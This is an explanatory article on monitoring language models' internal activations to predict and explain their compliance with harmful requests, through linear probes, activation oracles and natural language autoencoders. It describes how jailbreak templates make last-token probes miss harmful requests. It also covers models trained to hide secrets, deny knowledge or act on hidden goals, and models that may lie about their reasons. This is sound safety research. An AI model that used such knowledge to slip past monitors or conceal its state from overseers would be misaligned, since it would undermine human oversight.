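# Explaining in words why a language model was about to comply with a harmful request, from its internal state

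## What it means for a model to be about to comply, and how a monitor detects it

Explaining in words why a language model was about to comply with a harmful request is a problem in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A company that runs a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can record the numbers the model computes while it processes a request. A small classifier, called a probe, can use those numbers to predict that a harmful answer is coming. But the probe gives only a score, and two requests with the same score can lead to harmful answers for quite different reasons. Researchers have therefore begun to build verbalizers, models that take the same numbers as input and produce English about them, so that a person can read what the first model was representing when the probe flagged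 the request.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and it produces its answer one token at a time. Inside the model, each token has a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers (Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80), and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its contents for one token at one layer are called an activation. Layers can also use information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a request can reflect the whole request. It can also contain information the request doesn't state, including signs of what the model will answer.

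Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, usually by showing them examples of good refusals and rewarding refusals in practice conversations. This training works most of the time. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse, often by putting the request inside another frame, such as a role-play. Compliance, in this literature, means giving the harmful help. Researchers rarely label thousands of answers themselves and instead have another model, called a judge, do it, so a probe for compliance strictly predicts the judge's label.

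### A prediction made before the harmful text appears

"About to comply" can sound like a claim about intentions. The working definition is plainer: it is a prediction, computed from activations that exist before the harmful text does, that the answer will contain the harmful help. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, wrote the prediction as a product:

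p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

One classifier estimates from the activations how likely the request is to be harmful, and a second estimates how likely the model is to comply. The product of the two is high only when a request is both harmful and likely to succeed. With invented values, a request for a weapon might get 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.1, for a model that nearly always refuses such requests, and a request for a bread recipe might get 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The product is a proper probability only if the second factor is the chance of compliance *given that* the request is harmful, and Han and colleagues do describe the second classifier as measuring the tendency to follow unsafe instructions. When the product passed 0.5, their system, SafeSwitch, pushed the model towards a refusal. They based the two factors on their observation that models represent the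 harm in a request and the decision to refuse it largely separately.

A monitor can predict compliance from early activations only if the outcome is settled enough by then. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured how settled the outcome is in four open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A probe trained on the activation of the first reasoning token separated eventual refusals from eventual compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A control given only the token itself, without its activation, scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the pooled prompts, so the signal was in the activation rather than the word.

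Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions across the prompt. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, about when the model had processed the whole request. In another test, they cut off the written reasoning after its first fifth and had the model finish it eight times. The eight answers nearly always agreed, either all complying or all refusing. Those four models can therefore reasonably be described as about to comply when they have written almost nothing.

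In other models, the outcome settles later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score through the reasoning of several models and found that, in those with poor safety results, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped abruptly at the last tokens. A monitor that read such a model early would have wrongly predicted a refusal. Phi and Qwen3 models showed little or no drop. A claim that a model "was about to comply" therefore always needs to specify a moment, and the right moment to look depends on the model.

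### How a linear probe turns activations into an alarm

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. A developer builds one as follows.

1. She collects a set of prompts, runs the target model (the model she wants to monitor) on each, and has a judge label every answer 1 for compliance or 0 for refusal.
2. For each prompt she saves the activation at one chosen layer and token. Call this list of numbers h.
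3. She fits a list of weights w, as long as h, and a single number b, so that score = sigmoid(w·h + b) comes out as close as possible to the labels.
4. She picks a threshold. From then on, any score above it raises an alarm.

The expression w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 1.2 becomes a score of 0.77, and a sum of −3 becomes 0.05. The weights w define one direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far the current activation lies along it, so the probe explains little about why the model was about to comply. Probes take little compute to run because the target model has already computed h, and only the weighted sum and the sigmoid remain.

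The threshold determines both the true positive rate, which is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. F1, the other common measure, applies to one fixed threshold. It combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (another name for the true positive rate) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

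Linear probes can score very well on these measures. In early work on "defection probes", Anthropic used them on the residual stream of models it had trained to act on a hidden goal when a trigger appeared. The probes predicted when the models would do so with AUROC above 99%. Those models had a single planted behaviour, though. Ordinary conversations are messier, and a probe with a good AUROC on them can still be a weak monitor.

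In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on data from other sources, which included medical notes and dialogues, mental health messages, and hostile prompts that testers had written to provoke models. The mean AUROC on the test sets was above 0.91, about level with medium-sized language models that used roughly a million times as much compute. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of harmless conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither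 could be used alone where a false alarm affects a user directly, and that a probe works better as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a slower monitor. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) had already found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which is a reason to use them together.

A probe's score can depend on a single word, and the score alone doesn't show when this happens. In one hand-written test prompt, a user said they had gone through the emergency exit doors to fetch a food delivery and asked whether that was very wrong. The probe flagged the prompt as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. It made the opposite error on a prompt praising "responsible" money laundering, which it failed to flag.

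What a probe detects also depends on the labels it was trained on. A probe for high-stakes conversations does not predict whether the model will comply, because a request for help with a poisoning is high-stakes even if the model refuses. Probes for compliance and probes for harmful requests often appear in the same papers and are easy to confuse.

### Which token the probe reads

A prompt may have thousands of tokens, each with its own activation, so developers have to choose which ones to examine. They usually choose the last token of the prompt, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then. But evidence that is clear in the middle of a prompt can fade by the end.

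Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, documented this with SafeSwitch-type probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda tested them on new harmful requests, the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that look dangerous. The last two columns come from a different detector that uses the whole token sequence.

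| Model | Plain harmful requests flagged | Same requests in a jailbreak, flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Whole-sequence detector: jailbreaks flagged | Whole-sequence detector: look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The last-token probes missed between 13% and 36% of the wrapped requests and flagged a quarter to a third of the harmless questions, so a lower threshold would have caught more wrapped requests only by flagging more harmless questions. A larger probe didn't help much. Widening its internal layer from 64 to 1,024 units raised detection by about 6 points for Llama and under 1 point for Mistral, and made detection worse for OLMo3.

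Doda then ran the same probes over every token of the prompts they had missed. In the 279 prompts where the original request could be found word for word inside the wrapper, the probe always fired on the request's tokens, but the signal was gone by the last token. Doda also tried using the highest score anywhere in the prompt, which flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless question in XSTest. A high score in mid-prompt is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the 279 detections should be treated with some caution. The probes were also trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may not mean much.

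The detector in the last two columns uses the pattern of activations across the whole sequence. Doda compressed each activation to 64 numbers and fitted one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model is a statistical description of how a sequence moves between a few states. The detector flags a new prompt if its sequence is more likely under the harmful model than the harmless one. It caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed. Doda uses it to diagnose where the evidence lies, and does not claim that it would withstand attackers who knew about it.

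Taking a maximum over tokens works much better when the probe is trained that way. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models. Some probes read only the last token, while others combined all the tokens of the prompt and reasoning before the final step. On harmful answers, the last-token probes averaged 72.0% AUROC, those that took an average over tokens 91.3%, and those that took a maximum 92.5%. The last-token probes did worse than both alternatives in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Their scores also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. McKenzie and colleagues had also found that the last-token probe performed consistently poorly, and Anthropic found that a moving average over tokens was one of the two best options for a first filter that uses little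 compute.

Differences in the labels partly explain why this result seems to conflict with the strong performance of Ri and colleagues' single-token probe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained most of their probes on datasets that others had labelled as harmful or harmless. When they trained probes on what the target model itself went on to do, as Ri and colleagues did, the last-token probes scored between 71% and 93%, still behind the others but by much less. It seems that a fixed position can work if it's the right one and the probe was trained on outcomes at that position.

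### Predicting the answer from the written reasoning

With a reasoning model, a monitor can use the written reasoning as evidence as well as the activations. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether activations are a better guide than that text. They used five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three were from the s1.1 series, and two smaller ones had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. All five had been further trained on long written reasoning, which tends to erode refusal. The prompts came from three standard collections of harmful requests, StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Given the request and the reasoning, a monitor had to predict whether the final answer would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe.

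The reasoning was often misleading. In one example the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, and then answered. Chan and colleagues compared a linear probe, which reads the activation at the end of a sentence of reasoning, with several monitors that read the text: GPT-4.1 and its small version GPT-4.1-nano, o4-mini, a fine-tuned text classifier, and the harmfulness classifiers that come with the three collections. Seven graduate students also took part in a small comparison with 100 training examples and 60 test cases, in which the probe did best, ahead of GPT-4.1 with the same 100 examples in its prompt. The students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Interviews suggested that they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

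In the larger comparison, the F1 scores treat "safe" as the class to find, because safe answers were rarer. For s1.1-7B on StrongReject, guessing "safe" at random, as often as safe answers occur, gave an F1 of 27.0. The best text-based monitor reached 52.1 and the probe 69.1. On SORRY-Bench they scored 52.0 and 71.1, and on HarmBench 65.0 and 73.7. A later abstract of the paper gives an average gain of 13 points over the best alternative. The probe's lead is well supported for the s1.1 models but less well supported for the others. For the R1-based Llama model the gain was about 6 points. On a second measure, which averages over all thresholds, a text classifier beat the probe for that model and, narrowly, for the R1-based Qwen model.

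The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. For s1-7B models, its F1 rose roughly linearly from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Probes trained only on finished reasoning did better at these early predictions than probes trained specifically to make them. Chan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the outcome is often largely fixed early on.

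The text monitors in that study are now well behind the best available, but the gap remained when Chrabąszcz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash among the readers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69% to 88% AUROC, depending on the target model, while probes that were trained on the target's own outcomes and took a maximum over tokens scored 93% to 97%. On the hardest cases, where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, the probes caught only about 40% at a false positive rate of 5%. These cases made up 3% to 12% of the samples, and they are the ones where reading the internal state would help an operator most.

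### What the score leaves out

An accurate prediction that a model will comply may still leave an operator unable to decide what to do. Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a young man opens his neighbour's front door while the neighbour is on holiday, and wants the work on the lock described accurately enough for a reader to follow. The probe returns 0.93, and the model is indeed about to supply working instructions. Four different explanations might account for this.

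- The activations may contain no sign of harm. The model is processing a request for a story, and the door is scenery. The developer then needs to train the model on harmful requests in fictional dress, so that it recognises them.
- The activations may register a burglary quite plainly, and the fictional frame may outweigh it. More practice at spotting burglaries would achieve little here. What has to change is the weight the model gives to the frame, for instance by training it to write the scene and leave out the usable detail.
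- The model may be treating the user as someone with a right to open the door, say a locksmith, or a friend who is looking after the house. This is a realistic possibility: Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, found that a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions depends on what sort of person it takes the user to be, and that some kinds of user lead it to a more charitable reading of the same question. The repair may lie outside the model altogether, in a check on who the user is.
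- The model may be treating the conversation as a test, in which there is no neighbour and no door. If so, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, and the developer should start by repairing the test.

These four reasons can overlap, and there may be a fifth that nobody has listed. A probe trained only on outcomes can't distinguish them, because all four lead to the same label, "complied". A developer could train a separate probe for each reason, but only for the reasons she thought of beforehand. McKenzie and colleagues describe this as a practical weakness of probes in general, since someone must decide in advance which concepts to monitor and gather data for each, and any concept they overlook goes unmonitored. A free-text explanation might avoid that limit, provided that it is true.

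### Three kinds of claim in an explanation

Suppose a verbalizer produces this sentence about the lock request: "The user has framed a break-in as fiction; the model represents the request as harmful but is complying because of the fictional frame." This explanation contains three claims of different kinds, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The statement that the user framed a break-in as fiction is a claim about the conversation. Anyone can check it by reading the transcript, so the operator learns nothing new from it. A language model without access to the activations could have written it.

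To say that the model represents the request as harmful is to say that the activation encodes this information, meaning that someone could reliably recover it from those numbers. Testing this claim requires a probe for harm, data not used to train the probe, and controls to rule out simpler explanations. Ri and colleagues ran one such control with the first word of the reasoning, and the "emergency" prompt of McKenzie and colleagues shows how a probe can respond to a word instead of the concept it was meant to detect. Even if the claim is true, the information may play no part in what the model does, because activations hold a great deal that never affects the answer.

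A probe's accuracy at predicting compliance cannot establish that the model complies *because of* the fictional frame. If most of the jailbreaks in the probe's training data happened to be stories, it would learn to react to fiction and would score well, even if those requests had succeeded for some other reason, such as their length. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between activations and answers in their study may be correlation without causation. To support a causal claim, someone has to change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* did this for ordinary question-answering tasks. Probes on the last token before the written reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The experimenters then steered the model by adding a vector along the probe's direction to the activations as the model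 ran. This flipped the answer in more than half of cases but left many answers unchanged. Only the steering result bears on how the model reaches its answer, since the probes' accuracy concerns what the activations encode.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is about to comply, even though it often reads like an account of a decision. Ri and colleagues looked at places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They sampled 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. In about 74% of these episodes, at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed before the apparent change of mind began.

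## Asking a trained reader questions about the activations

When the probe fires on the lock request, the operator usually has a particular question, such as whether the model represents the request as fiction or the user as a locksmith. The answer would help her choose a repair. One approach is therefore to train a language model that takes activations and a question in English as input and writes an answer. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) named this task in *LatentQA*, first released in 2024. "Latents" is another word for activations, and QA stands for question answering.

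Pan and colleagues' main reason for using a trained reader is that, unlike a probe, it isn't limited to properties chosen in advance. An operator can ask a new question by writing one sentence, so if she suspects that the model takes this user for a police instructor, she can ask about that at once. Pan and colleagues also trained their reader to predict features of answers the target model had not yet written, so that a developer could notice a tendency before it reached the output. An operator is in the same position when her compliance monitor fires before the model has written its answer.

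Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add a practical reason to use a trained reader. Most tools for interpreting activations need a specialist to adapt them to each new problem, while a reader that handles any question needs training only once. They accept that the reader is itself a black box and gives its answer without the steps that led to it.

### From patching to training

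Two earlier methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, required no training. An experimenter copied an activation from one run of a model into another run of the same model, hoping the model could describe it in words. The results were often unreliable. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a statistical mismatch between the activation, which comes from a middle layer, and the word embedding it replaces (the word's starting list of numbers).

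Pan and colleagues kept the patch but trained the copy that receives it, which they call the decoder. Training required activations with known meanings, and nobody can tell what an activation means by looking at it, so they set the meaning themselves by putting an instruction in front of an ordinary question. Given "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", for example, the target model replied in pirate talk. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the exchange, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". The decoder then learned to produce that answer from the activations.

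In some examples, Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction's activations so that the decoder couldn't learn to copy the word "pirate" from them. They kept only the activations of the question about the sky, which come later and still carry traces of the instruction. The finished dataset had 16,732 examples.

In one test, Llama-3-8B had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person, and the decoder had to identify the person from the activations on the user's messages alone. For comparison, GPT-4 read the whole dialogue without the instruction. The decoder's accuracy was 18.7 points above GPT-4's on a list of 25 scientists, who are hard to tell apart, and 2.7 points above on an easier, mixed list. SelfIE was at least 76 points behind the decoder on both lists, so the training clearly mattered. The lead over GPT-4 matters less here, because the decoder recovered an instruction that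 was in the target model's context and that an operator normally has too. The result doesn't establish that the decoder could recover a judgement the model had formed by itself.

### How an activation oracle answers a question

Karvonen and colleagues call their reader an activation oracle. It is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. An operator would use one on the lock request as follows.

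1. She runs the target model on the conversation and saves the activations of, say, the last three tokens at a middle layer.
2. She writes a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, one placeholder token per saved activation, and her question: "Layer 40: ? ? ? Is this request part of a fictional story?"
3. As the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds one saved activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder, just after the second layer.
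4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and it writes an answer one token at a time, like any other language model.

The oracle never receives the text of the conversation. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the saved one, the addition in step 3 is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h as a vector. Dividing v by its own length and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the two equally long. If h has length 5 and v has length 200, the software shrinks v to length 5 before adding it, so activations from different layers all arrive at a comparable strength. Pan and colleagues had replaced h with v outright. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at this layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to addition.

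The training set had about a million examples of three kinds.

| Kind of training data | Where the activations come from | Example of a question | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (from Pan and colleagues) | Chats in which the target model follows an instruction about its persona or behaviour | "What is the assistant's tone?" | 64,000 |
| Yes/no classification | Reviews, factual statements and other short texts | "Is this statement true?" | 336,000 |
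| Text prediction | Web pages and chat logs | What are the tokens before, or after, this point? | 600,000 |

The hidden instructions train the oracle on open questions about how a model is behaving. The classification tasks have definite answers and cover properties such as sentiment, truth and verb tense. Text prediction needs no labels because the text itself supplies the right answer, so developers can generate as much training data as they like. But it also rewards the oracle for reconstructing nearby text, which leads to the text inversion objection that an oracle may answer from the reconstructed text alone.

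Each of the three kinds of training data seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues compared mixtures across twelve combinations of model and test, and the mixture with all three kinds did best in ten of them. When they held the total at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included text prediction still beat one without it on most measures. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took about 10 hours on a single high-end processor.

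None of the seven classification datasets is about harm or refusal, so an operator who asks whether the fictional frame is outweighing the harm is relying on the oracle to generalise well beyond its training.

### Tests on models that keep secrets

Karvonen and colleagues measured that kind of generalisation on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hold undisclosed information. The right answer is known for these models but doesn't appear in the visible text. The team had trained each oracle only on the original model, before the fine-tuning.

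Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B played the game Taboo, each giving hints to one secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. When the experimenters asked for the word, the model gave a reply that didn't reveal it. The oracle then received the activations and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a second test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions without ever revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. A third group of models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the oracle identified the gender correctly about 97% of the time.

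Methods that don't use the model's internal state were harder to beat, but the oracle equalled or beat them on two of the three tasks. The best of these methods made the model complete a sentence that began "The secret is". The oracle was also simpler to use than the earlier internal methods, some of which took four hand-tuned steps. It needed one question, although the experimenters wrote two versions for each task and kept the better one.

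For a fourth task, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or risky sports advice. The oracle received the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on an innocuous prompt, and an auditing agent used its descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning was about. The average grade was 2 out of 5, the same as an existing method's. This was close to the highest grade achievable in practice, because most of these models gave almost no misaligned answers outside their topic.

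Another test used models that had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite food, and a prompt that contained only a name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained copy to about 14% with the full oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of questions about these facts correctly, so the oracle's answers missed much of what those models could state.

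These results are good evidence that an oracle can report something absent from the text, but much weaker evidence that its answer to a single alert can be trusted. On Taboo, the oracle was wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when its confidence is low, since they didn't train it to express uncertainty. Each model tested also had one narrow, planted behaviour, and none of the tests involved explaining why a model was about to comply with a harmful request.

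### What the 2026 training recipe changed

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on safety-related tasks and found them of little use, partly because many answers were vague or invented. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix the training by changing four things. They measured the effect on Qwen3-8B with AObench, a set of eleven tests on which a score of 0 means no better than chance.

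The largest single gain came from new conversational data, which alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues suspected that many questions in Pan and colleagues' dataset were about prompt details that the activations hardly retain, so training on them would reward guessing. In their replacement, another language model splits a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the later part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but might be answerable from the activations for that part. This is close to the operator's problem, since she too wants to know about something the model has not yet written.

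They also replaced the web pages in the text-prediction task with text the target model had generated itself (on-policy text). Predicting this text should depend more on what the target was computing, because an oracle can predict how a web page continues mostly by knowing the earlier text. The argument is sensible, but the measured gain was small, from 0.244 to 0.274.

The other changes were to the activations given to the oracle, which originally came from one layer at a time. Moving from the middle layer to one about 62% of the way up added 0.025 to the total score, and feeding in five neighbouring layers together added 0.05. Doubling the strength of the inserted activation had little effect on the total, but it raised a combined score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

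With all four changes, the score reached 0.435. Bauer and colleagues call the gains marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. The new oracle follows instructions better and gives more specific answers, though its specificity score rose only from 0.076 to 0.205.

Bauer and colleagues found that an operator can improve the oracle's answers without retraining anything by giving it activations from more tokens. On a task where the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation alone and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20, it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. Repeated sampling also helps. On Taboo, they drew ten answers per case and kept a case only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy was 46.6% without this filter and 94.3% on the cases that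 passed, but only about a fifth of the cases did.

### Scoring the margin between two answers

Oracles often do worse on yes/no questions than they could, given the information in their output. On a test for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. They therefore ignored the word and compared the logits, the raw scores a language model computes for each possible next token, of "Yes" and "No". Ranking the same answers by the difference between the two logits gave an AUROC of 0.83.

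With invented numbers, suppose the question is "Does the model represent this request as harmful?" For a bread recipe, the logits might be 1 for "Yes" and 4 for "No", a margin of −3. For the lock request they might be 3 and 4, a margin of −1. The oracle writes "No" both times. But the share of probability on "Yes", out of the total on the two words, is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = sigmoid(margin)

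which gives 0.05 for the recipe and 0.27 for the lock. The operator can see that the second request is much closer to a "Yes".

*Telling FIBS* (2026) used a ratio of this kind to compare models' false denials of hidden goals with honest answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used forced choice to check whether a model took a conversation for a test. The oracle had to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment". The experimenters asked with the options in both orders and averaged the margins, in case the oracle favoured the last option.

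Forced choice gives up the open-ended answer that made the oracle attractive. The operator gets a score instead and needs some labelled cases to set a threshold, though she can still define the property in a sentence. If she already has plenty of labelled data, a linear probe is probably the better tool. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, and a probe takes far less compute.

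### Blind spots

An oracle can also fail to report information that is clearly present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that when an oracle was trained on activations from the model that was hiding something, it often got worse at reporting exactly what that model was hiding.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave hints, and others refused to help. They then trained an oracle on each copy, using the same questions and texts each time, so the oracles differed only in which model supplied the activations. The table shows the results for copies that gave hints and were trained only on Taboo. A close guess is the word itself or a near synonym, such as "banner" for "flag".

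| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word recovered | Exact word or close guess |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported, probably because this version of the game was easier. It used five common words and took activations from replies that often contained hints. All the oracles did worse on the copies that refused to help, and their scores were closer together.

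Each oracle fails on the word that its own model was trained to hide. Bersia and Gaintseva trained another model to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and ran the single-word oracles on it. When the model was giving a hint, the oracle from the "leaf" model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011, compared with 0.060 for the oracle from the original model. The "leaf" model's oracle still gave "moon" 0.239. The oracle from the "moon" model was weak on "moon" instead.

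When the target was giving hints, a linear probe on the oracle's own late-layer activations was about 93% accurate at identifying which of the five words the target was hiding, where guessing would score 20%. The information had therefore reached the oracle's late layers but still didn't appear in its answer. The oracle also gave an operator no sign of uncertainty. In one comparison on the "leaf" model, its top word had an average probability of 0.86, while "leaf" had 0.28.

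A plausible cause is that the secret word leaves a trace in nearly all the training activations, regardless of the right answer to the question. The trace then doesn't help the oracle answer, so training teaches the oracle to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva did not establish this, but they traced part of the problem to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle. Removing the adapter's changes from those layers raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They tested this on only 20 samples per word, and only for the word each oracle was missing, so it is not yet a fix.

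A remedy is to train the oracle on a version of the model that lacks the hidden trait, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This works if such a version exists and the developer knows which one it is. A trait that arose early in training may be present in every version the developer has.

Unlike a Taboo word, harm varies from request to request, so an oracle should be less likely to learn to ignore it. If the explanation above is right, an oracle is more likely to miss a model's standing dispositions, such as treating every conversation as a test or always complying when a request is framed as fiction. Bersia and Gaintseva tested neither, and they used only one base model.

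### When the oracle finds "no sign of harmful intent"

Suppose the operator asks about the lock request and the oracle answers that there is no sign of harmful intent. The model may have missed the burglary, but the oracle could also give this answer because it has a blind spot, because it leans towards "No", or because the operator saved activations from the end of the prompt, where Doda found that the signal of harm can fade. The wording of her question may also be the cause. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), changing only the question raised an oracle's correct answers from 2 to 11 out of 16.

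She can narrow this down with a positive control. She puts exactly the same question to activations from requests that the model clearly recognises as burglary, such as ones it refuses while naming the crime. If the oracle finds no harmful intent there either, its answer about the lock request is worthless. If the margin is much higher on the known cases, the negative answer carries some weight, though this wouldn't show that the oracle is reliable on other crimes, such as fraud.

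A separate probe for harm offers a second check, since probes found the hidden words that Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles failed to report. If a well-tested probe detects harm and the oracle reports none, the oracle has probably missed something. An operator who can run neither check can log only that the oracle reported no harm, because she doesn't know whether the model represented any.

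## Describing the activations in free text: natural language autoencoders

An operator can ask an oracle only about explanations she has already thought of, but the model may be about to comply with the lock request for some other reason. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes an activation and, without needing a question, writes a few short paragraphs about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). They train the NLA by having a second model rebuild the activation from the text alone.

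### The case for a description without a question

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experience of auditing models before release, investigators of odd behavior usually start with suspicions still too vague to turn into a precise question. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. NLA explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the team to suspect, and later find, faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They find it hard to imagine what question to an oracle would have led them to the same observation.

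They also argue that a language model answering questions about an activation can guess from the wording of the question. If the operator asks whether the model takes the user for a locksmith, the question already contains the word "locksmith", and a capable language model can build a plausible answer around it while getting little from the activation. An NLA isn't given the word, so if its text mentions a locksmith, that is better evidence that the idea came from the activation.

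Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their own oracles on the question-answering data from Pan and colleagues. Simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. For a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason involving how memorable a brand name was. They add that their simple training recipe probably made both problems worse, but *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the publicly released oracles also invented details.

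A third argument is that an NLA can learn from any text, because the activation itself is the training target. Its training therefore needn't be limited to properties that researchers have thought to label. An oracle, by contrast, learns from activations whose meaning somebody already knows, such as those that follow a hidden instruction.

The operator could also ask the target model why it was about to comply. But the model might lie, or it might draw a conclusion it hadn't drawn at the time, because it would have the whole conversation in front of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA has less room for new inferences because it gets only one activation, and that the pressure to reconstruct the activation may make it report honestly even when the target model is dishonest. But they also list as a limitation that a full language model writes the NLA's text and can infer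 more than the activation contains.

There is much better reason to trust what an NLA mentions than to draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Its text has room for four or five points, and harm may not be among them. A model may also be unable to put some of what an activation holds into words, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. If an explanation of the lock request doesn't mention burglary, an operator should therefore still check for it with an oracle or a probe.

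### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer, which writes the text, is a full copy. The reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation, keeps only the layers up to the one the original activation came from. They would work as follows on the lock request.

1. The operator saves one activation, h, from the last token of the request at a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
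2. The software scales h to a fixed strength and inserts it into the verbalizer's prompt, in place of one word embedding. The rest of the prompt never changes. It asks for four or five snippets of text describing the vector.
3. The verbalizer writes a text, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
4. The reconstructor processes z inside another fixed prompt. The software takes its activation at the final token, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. The result, AR(z), is an estimate of h.

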